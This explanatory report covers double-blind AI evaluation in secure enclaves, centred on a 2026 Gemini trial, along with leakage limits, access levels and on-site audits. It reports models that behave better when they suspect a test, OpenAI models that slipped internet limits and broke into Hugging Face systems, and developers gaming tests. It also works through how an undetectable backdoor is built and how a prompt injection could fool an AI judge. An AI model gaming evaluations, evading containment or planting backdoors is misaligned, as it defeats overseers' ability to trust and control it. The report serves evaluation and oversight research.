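On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides used assets they actually wanted to keep secret. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists its weights as closed. The model was more than a year old by then, so leaking it would probably have harmed Google much less than leaking a new flagship model.

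Two evaluators tested it in turn. The first was AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, drawing on a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language. The second evaluator, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

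The enclave was a rented machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. This choice of hardware may have revealed a limit on the model's size. If the uncompressed weights fitted into the GPU's 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, there were at most 40 billion of them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive.

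Trask and colleagues set out the procedure for such a test as follows:

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks which software it is running.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. An evaluator can use a fake model to find errors in its code before the real test. With a standard interface, they can skip this step.
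4. Each party uploads its code, with the secret parts redacted, along with its model or questions.
5. Each party reads the other's redacted code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

### Approving code that nobody can fully read

Redaction addresses the problem the 2024 trial left unsolved. The program that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets, and the program that scores the model's answers may too. But if each side hides its code, neither side can tell whether the other's program will copy its secrets out of the enclave.

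The proposed solution relies on secret programs being built from small operations that are not secret. A language model mostly multiplies and adds lists of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. A developer can redact the lines that show how the model combines these functions. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list. The list includes arithmetic but excludes anything that could send data over a network or save them somewhere from which they would be sent. Without learning how the model works, the evaluator knows that the hidden code cannot send out the evaluation questions. An evaluator can redact its own code in a similar way.

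This protects the questions but does not prevent cheating on the test. The hidden code could use only permitted arithmetic and still replace the model's answer with a refusal whenever a prompt looked like part of a safety test. To rule this out, the evaluator would need some assurance that customers get the same code and weights, such as the fingerprint check in *Attestable Audits*.

Redaction also does little to protect the weights if the evaluator receives long outputs. A hidden scoring program might use only permitted operations and still copy weights into a result that looks ordinary. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, which describes a prototype enclave for parties that distrust each other, recommends strict limits on what leaves the enclave, down to a single yes or no. That was not possible in the Gemini trial, because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers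 themselves. Google could accept this partly because any customer can get answers from the model, but it would still want to be sure that AVERI received nothing else.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

The trial did not fully follow the procedure. Gemini's code uses Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict all of it to the permitted list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The model communicated with the rest of the system through a channel that links programs on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection. This made an accidental leak less likely, but it did not guarantee that the hidden code could not open a connection.

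AVERI also could not fully check the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open, Google publishes its expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and confirm that the result is identical. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say enclaves should have both reproducible builds and separate verification by each participant, and they acknowledge that this trial fell short.

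Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. It could in principle have approved an altered operating system through its own verification service, without help from Intel or NVIDIA. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that an operator would need the chip maker's help to read the data. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is too strong if it covers deliberate cheating by Google, though it seems fair as a description of protection against careless logging, the most common worry about benchmark contamination.

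There is no sign that Google wanted to cheat, and it had little to gain from learning how an old model would be tested. The 2024 Microsoft enclave had a similar flaw, since Microsoft helped to verify its own attestation, but Microsoft did not own the model. Moving the Gemini test to another company's cloud would have removed part of the conflict of interest, but Google would have had to send its weights to an enclave in a competitor's data centre.

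The evaluators were not complete outsiders either. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google, Google DeepMind and AVERI as members of the working group behind AILuminate. MLCommons did not share the prompts widely within that group, and the prompts' suppliers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. The prompts' secrecy therefore depended first on contracts and then on the enclave. Google was also an early funder of PySyft, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. A first trial almost has to involve organisations that know one another, but an account from someone who took no part would be useful.

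### Scores, speed and paperwork

Trask and colleagues report that the test worked, but they give no scores, number of prompts or running time. They could have published the scores without revealing any prompts, so secrecy does not explain why the scores are missing. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden prompts produced a different result from public ones, which would have been evidence about contamination.

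The paper also doesn't report how much the enclave slowed the test, and relies on the usual figure of under 5%. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave software, describe a separate trial that measured this. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33% when Pour Demain used a tool that records the model's internal activity. The trial showed that an enclave can hold a much larger model than Flash-Lite, but because the weights were public, it didn't test whether a developer would hand over secret ones.

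Computation does seem to be a minor obstacle, as Trask and colleagues claim. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured on eight protected B200s, running all 12,000 private AILuminate prompts with 256-token answers would take about 35 minutes.

There is less evidence for their view that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The 2024 call is the only trial with a published breakdown of the time, and most of the time in a five-question test was bound to go to work done by people. Nobody has published how many hours the review or the contracts took in the Gemini trial. Gemini's proprietary functions also presented an engineering problem that prevented AVERI from checking the code, and better contracts would not have solved it.

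Code review could become quicker if evaluators reused the same approved program with new questions. Trask and colleagues describe the long-term goal as a standard process with almost no human effort. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* compares agreeing on a program to negotiating a contract, where one party drafts and the other edits. Agreement would be harder if the program used another language model to judge the answers, because the two sides would also have to agree on its instructions and predict how it would treat data they had not seen.

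### From willing partners to hostile ones

These trials are good evidence that double-blind evaluation is feasible. Two organisations with real secrets agreed on terms, and commercially available hardware ran the test. This evidence is useful because an arrangement that is sound in theory can still fail if a company's security staff refuse to approve it.

The pilots are much weaker evidence about what would happen if one side wanted the test to fail. The approval step gives each party a veto. A hostile developer could keep finding faults in the evaluator's code, or insist on fewer redactions until it could work out what was being tested. A developer that had rented the enclave could also switch it off when the answers started to look bad. A regulator could respond by setting a deadline for approvals and treating an unexplained shutdown as a failed test, but a voluntary trial has no such rules.

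A hostile developer would also have little reason to remove the proprietary functions that AVERI agreed to overlook. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that rewriting the code would take too long. The evaluator would then have to either run code it could not check or not test the model at all. AVERI's choice was reasonable with a cooperative partner but would be risky with a developer that planned to use the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that such a developer could train its model to behave safely only on the tasks in the test, or to hide its abilities on them.

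No leak is known, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. AVERI could check for one kind of leak later by testing future Gemini models on both the prompts used in the trial and similar prompts from the unused reserve. A much better score on the used prompts would suggest that they had entered the training data. But if a developer had read the prompts and trained its model on the same general subjects, the model might improve on both sets, and the comparison would then miss the leak.

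Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could guard against the model itself. They suggest that if a highly capable model tried to alter its own weights or break out of its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the test would stop. This would require repeated checks while the model runs, because an ordinary attestation report describes the software at only one moment.

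Paying outsiders to attack the system would test its security better. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a review of a different enclave service, which found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the enclave loaded a settings file after measuring its software. A dishonest employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used that file to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked normal. A trial between willing partners would not have revealed that flaw.

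## What an evaluator can learn about a model whose weights stay hidden

The argument for private evaluation is that useful tests need access to the model, developers refuse access that would expose the weights, and protected computation can give evaluators access without exposing them. If so, protected computation allows better oversight than outsiders can manage now. Bucknall and colleagues make the fullest case for this and add that evaluators need privacy too. They are more cautious about protected computation itself. In 2025 they called enclaves a promising area for future work and pointed out that the GPT-2 trial had only run a benchmark.

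### Why developers refuse access

Developers want to hide more than a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a model's design could therefore save a lot of money without stealing the weights. Developers also guard versions of their models that lack safety training. Evaluators want access to these versions because they show the most harm a model could do.

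Trask and colleagues say that developers give some evaluators direct access to a model's weights for certain high-stakes tests, though mainly to people with close ties to the company, such as its own employees. Other evaluators struggle to get this access.

An enclave removes only some of a company's reasons for refusing outside access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of such access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. They also list the discovery of ways around a model's safeguards. An evaluator who finds one still knows it after the test, however well the enclave protects the weights. Encryption also doesn't address a company's worry about a bad result.

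Protected computation makes it harder for a developer to refuse a test by citing the security of its weights. But most outside tests are still voluntary, so this helps a regulator with legal powers more than a nonprofit that depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Which tests need more than answers

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes also the reasoning text the model writes first. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the evaluator see the gradients and all the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes), and change the activations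 during a run.

Access to a model's next-token probabilities mainly saves the evaluator effort. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An evaluator who sees only answers could ask the question 1,000 times and would typically get between 16 and 24 dangerous answers. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single run.

Other tests are hardly possible with answers alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. The space of possible prompts is too large to search by trial and error. If an attacker may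 add 20 tokens to a prompt and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change just one of them. A gradient roughly ranks all two million at once by how much each would raise the chance of a harmful answer.

An evaluator can use fine-tuning to test whether a model that refuses to discuss a virus has lost the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. If a short round of extra training recovers the knowledge, the model had it all along, and a thief or a customer with fine-tuning access could recover it too.

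*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works with any design and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The table shows how the requirements differ.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What the test needs | What a person has to see |
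|---|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Answers | One percentage |
| How likely is a rare dangerous choice? | Next-token probabilities | One probability |
| Does the model suspect that it is being tested? | Reasoning text and activations | The share of prompts affected |
| Does that suspicion change its behaviour? | The ability to edit the reasoning or the activations | Two percentages |
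| Has training removed dangerous knowledge? | Fine-tuning | Scores before and after |
| Can a search find a new jailbreak? | Gradients | Yes or no, or the jailbreak itself |

### Letting a program see what a person cannot

An evaluator can learn much more about a hidden model by running a program inside an enclave than by sending encrypted prompts to the developer's server. Inside an enclave, the evaluator's program could read every weight, fine-tune a copy of the model, record the score and delete the copy, while the evaluator's staff would learn only the score. An institute that sends encrypted prompts gets black-box access, because the server returns only what the developer has agreed to compute. Functional encryption could in principle release a single measurement without an enclave, but practical versions handle only simple functions.

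*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, builds on this idea with a design it calls a "de facto glass-box". The model runs in an enclave, and a standard interface gives the evaluator's program analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. A controlled exit limits what information leaves the enclave. The design is meant to find properties that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities and hazardous knowledge that training failed to remove.

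For example, the evaluator's program could request one layer's activations from the interface while the model processes 500 prompts, half of them obvious tests and half ordinary requests. It would use those activations to train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two groups apart. It would then apply the probe to 1,000 safety questions and count how many the probe classifies as tests. The exit would release only that count.

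The enclave hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but someone still has to build and test the interface. The think tank Pour Demain has done part of this work. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe its design, which lets an evaluator record and steer activations, see which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, and compute gradients with respect to the input. Pour Demain tried this in an enclave with an existing tool from the UK's AI institute.

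The tool slowed the model down more than the enclave did. In one comparison, a run without confidential mode took 0.445 seconds without the tool and 1.567 seconds with it. Turning on confidential mode raised the second figure to 2.168 seconds. The tool cannot use recorded command sequences, which normally keep the delays of confidential mode small. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for layers that nobody is inspecting. Even without that fix, the combined slowdown is about fivefold, far smaller than FHE's.

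*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also reports that developers have put less in place than is technically possible. This seems true of the glass-box proposal, which so far has more design work than evidence to support it.

### How much a result can leak

The controlled exit limits how much of the weights an evaluator can extract. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so 10,000 results carry at most 10,000 bits, even if the evaluator's program is malicious and uses every result to leak part of a weight. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other outputs, using the dimensions of Llama-3-8B.

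| Released output | Most it can carry | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pass-or-fail results | 10,000 bits | 0.000008% |
| 10,000 answers of 256 tokens | 44 million bits | 0.03% |
| Every layer's output for 10,000 tokens | 21 billion bits | 16% |
| One gradient covering every weight | 128 billion bits | 100% |

Raw activations and gradients are therefore far more dangerous to release than answers. They also reveal weights even when nobody is trying to smuggle the weights out. For example, if a model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights.

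Next-token scores also leak a model's hidden dimension. The model computes these scores by multiplying a short list of activations by a large matrix, and the hidden dimension is the length of that list. Suppose the list has two numbers, u and v, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores u, v and u + v. The third score always equals the sum of the first two, and an evaluator who notices this over many prompts learns that the list has only two numbers. Carlini and others used such patterns to find the hidden dimension of commercial models. Bucknall and colleagues cite this work and think legal agreements could manage the risk.

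Small secrets are much harder to protect than weights. A hidden instruction of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, so 10,000 pass-or-fail results could reveal all of it. A 256-bit cryptographic key would need only 256 results, and a single result could reveal whether a certain book was in the training data. Releasing only the total number of passes reduces the most a test can reveal from 10,000 bits to less than 14, but an evaluator who can run the test 1,000 times gets 1,000 totals. A limit on leakage therefore has to cover all the runs together. It also has to cover less obvious signals, such as timing. If a program can be written to finish at any time within an hour, and the evaluator can time it to the second, the finishing time can reveal almost 12 more bits.

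Test questions are also small secrets, and two questions of 500 characters each fit into 10,000 bits. An exit limit that protects the weights could still let the developer's program send whole questions back to the developer, so anything the developer receives needs a much stricter limit.

Counting bits is also a poor way to measure the risk of imitation. A rival doesn't need the exact weights if it can train its own model on good answers from the original. Hurel and colleagues call this risk capability reconstruction. The risk is a reason to limit long answers, even though they contain only a tiny fraction of the weights, but it applies equally to answers sold to ordinary customers.

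### Finding mistakes without seeing the answers

Restricting the output makes a test harder to debug. Suppose a model scores 51% on questions where the evaluator expected 60%. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have written "Option B" where the scoring program accepts only "B". A person reading ten answers would quickly notice the formatting error. In *Attestable Audits*, formatting errors lowered a score, and the researchers could see why because nothing was hidden from them.

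Full transcripts of a developer's internal tests are similarly useful because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they can show whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. Safety evaluators should worry especially about inadequate testing, because a badly run test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safe. But Charnock and colleagues list full transcripts only at the most generous level of disclosure, and they warn that transcripts may contain hazardous information.

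An evaluator can find many errors in advance by practising on an open model. The enclave could also sort the failures into categories, such as refusals, wrong answers and answers in the wrong format, and release the counts, but the counts help only with problems the programmer thought of. Releasing 20 complete answers of 256 tokens each would usually solve the other problems, and the answers would carry at most 87,000 bits. The weights are 128 billion bits, so a developer can hardly refuse this release in order to protect them, though it might reasonably ask to check the answers for shorter secrets first.

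The controlled exit hinders research on a model's internals more. Someone looking for a hidden goal rarely knows in advance which layer or pattern to examine. They look at some activations, form a guess, test it and look again. If the activations are secret, every look needs approval, so the controlled exit suits established measurements better than open-ended investigation.

Evaluators also need information about the model and time to study it, not only access. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language. The result is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, as it may have. Encryption also can't fix a shortage of time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days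 is appropriate for most evaluations.

### The tested model and the deployed one

An evaluation score is useful only if it applies to the model that people use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial reason to submit one version for evaluation and deploy another, because the safest version may be less useful to customers. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about it. An identifier assigned by the developer doesn't prove which version is running, so it would need to be backed by attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. The attestation or proof would also have to cover the software around the model, which developers update far more often than the weights.

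Versions can also change for innocent reasons. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer describe the version released. An advantage of private evaluation is that once both sides have approved a test program, the enclave can rerun it on the final version within hours, without new negotiations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests hardware that could prove that a developer ran agreed tests at regular intervals during training.

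### Models that recognise a test

A model can still notice that it is being tested when the questions are hidden from its developer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness and argues that it undermines black-box results. A deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test and differently once released.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such suspicion affects behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it took covert actions, the secretive misbehaviour they were testing for. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits had opposite effects, it is unlikely that the editing itself caused the difference. Both experiments covered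 only one model and one kind of misbehaviour, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

An evaluator who reads only a model's reasoning can miss signs that the model is aware of being tested. Anthropic found unspoken signs of this awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model 6.5% of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the same tools as the developer's own staff.

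These results weaken the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. They also strengthen the case for glass-box enclaves, since evaluators need activations and developers don't want to release them. A double-blind test that returned only answers, like the Gemini trial, would miss the unspoken cases.

### Questions that nobody else can check

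Double-blind evaluation hides the test questions from outsiders, who then cannot find out whether any are ambiguous, too easy or marked against a wrong answer key. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, complain that developers already withhold the materials needed to check safety claims, so the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

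In response to this objection, Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body check evaluators' work and that the level of secrecy depend on the subject. Questions about weapons could stay private while those on less sensitive topics became public. An evaluator could also publish a random sample of its questions after each test and replace them with new ones. If a tenth of a 1,000-question benchmark were faulty, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one bad question. Replacing 50 questions after each test is practical for short prompts but not for a test made up of a few elaborate tasks.

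### Tests that need tools and networks

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Current models also work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, reading websites and sending messages. Testing an agent's hacking skills requires computers for it to attack, and testing its research skills may require a search engine.

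An enclave normally blocks outside connections because data could escape through them. Even a single web search could reveal the subject of a secret question. The evaluator can instead put a simulated network inside the enclave, with fake companies and copies of websites. This is also safer, because a model with a real connection could attack real systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

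However, a small simulated internet may look artificial, and a model that detects this may behave better than it would outside the simulation. The evaluator then has to choose between realism and containment, and would face the same choice even if the weights and questions were public. A sensible compromise is to pair the simulation with a probe for evaluation awareness, so that the evaluator at least knows how often the model detected the simulation.

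### Backdoors that open weights do not reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor in some models can stay hidden even from an evaluator with a full copy of the weights.

One of their constructions defeats black-box testing. The developer adds a check for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, hidden in details that don't otherwise matter, the model changes its answer. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid signature in any feasible number of tests. The proof applies to any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures exist. But the model has to contain the check, so someone who examined the weights might notice it.

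Another construction works even if the evaluator can examine the weights. It uses a network whose hidden units each compute cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights, b is another random number, and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training changes only the last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs and outputs the sign of that sum.

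A dishonest trainer picks a secret list s and chooses every g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus a half. For example, if s = (1, 2), the trainer could use g = (0.7, 0.4), since 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. Adding s to any input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. With b = 0.1, the unit gives 0.81 for the input (0, 0) and −0.81 for (1, 2). Every unit's output changes sign, so the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

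An auditor could easily find s if each unit had only two weights. With hundreds of weights and a small error in each g·s, finding s becomes a continuous version of learning with errors, the problem that FHE's security rests on. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can distinguish the tampered weights from ordinary random ones, even with access to the whole network and all the training data.

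The proof covers this kind of network, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a related result for a simple network with ReLU units, under another assumption. The proof does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this strong in a language model trained in the usual way. It also doesn't apply to every backdoor, and cruder ones may well leave traces in the activations. Still, it limits what an evaluator can guarantee from any inspection. Publishing the weights would not solve this problem, so it is not specific to private evaluation.

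Proofs of training would need an extra safeguard for the same reason. The dishonest trainer cheats only in its choice of random numbers, so it could still produce a valid proof that it followed the correct procedure. Someone else would have to supply the random numbers, or the parties would have to generate them jointly.

### Working on the developer's premises

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. Two on-site evaluations took place in 2026. In March, a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

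In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need access similar to an employee's to assess such risks. With that access, they can ask staff questions, read incident reports and follow up on surprises. An enclave can't offer this, because the weakness may be in the company's monitoring or internal permissions rather than in the model. Embedded evaluators can also use sensitive systems without taking copies away.

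Access was still limited. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, from which the developer may remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings.

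On-site work protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because questions typed into a company's computers can end up in its logs. The developer still takes some risk, since visitors may overhear things unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away, and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. An evaluator could also keep its secret questions in an enclave and use its access to the building to check that the enclave is testing the real product.

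### Contracts and intermediaries

Contracts cost less than these methods and cover things that cryptography can't, such as what a person remembers. They work best when a breach is easy to notice and prove. Benchmark contamination is hard to notice or prove, since even the developer may not know that its logs have entered a training set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an organisational safeguard called a clean team, whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions about competition. A developer could have such a team handle the test questions without showing them to the staff who train models.

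A trusted intermediary could hold both sides' secrets and run the test. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement for a model owner and a benchmark owner who both trust the intermediary. The intermediary can read everything, so it can debug the test and judge whether the questions are good. But a break-in would expose both the weights and the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control. An enclave also relies on outsiders, its chip makers and software developers, but they never need to see the secrets.

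Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AI model could act as the intermediary. It would run in an isolated environment, read both parties' private data, release an agreed answer and keep no memory of the rest. This could settle questions that are hard to write as an exact program, such as whether a developer's internal reports show that it broke its own safety rules.

The model would have to be trustworthy and hard to fool. A developer could hide instructions in its reports for the model to answer no. If the model were openly available, the developer could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. A secret model would be harder to practise on, but neither side could check it for bias. The parties could take a majority vote of five models from different suppliers, so that a trick would have to fool three of them. The vote would offer less protection if the models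 had learned from similar data and made the same mistakes.
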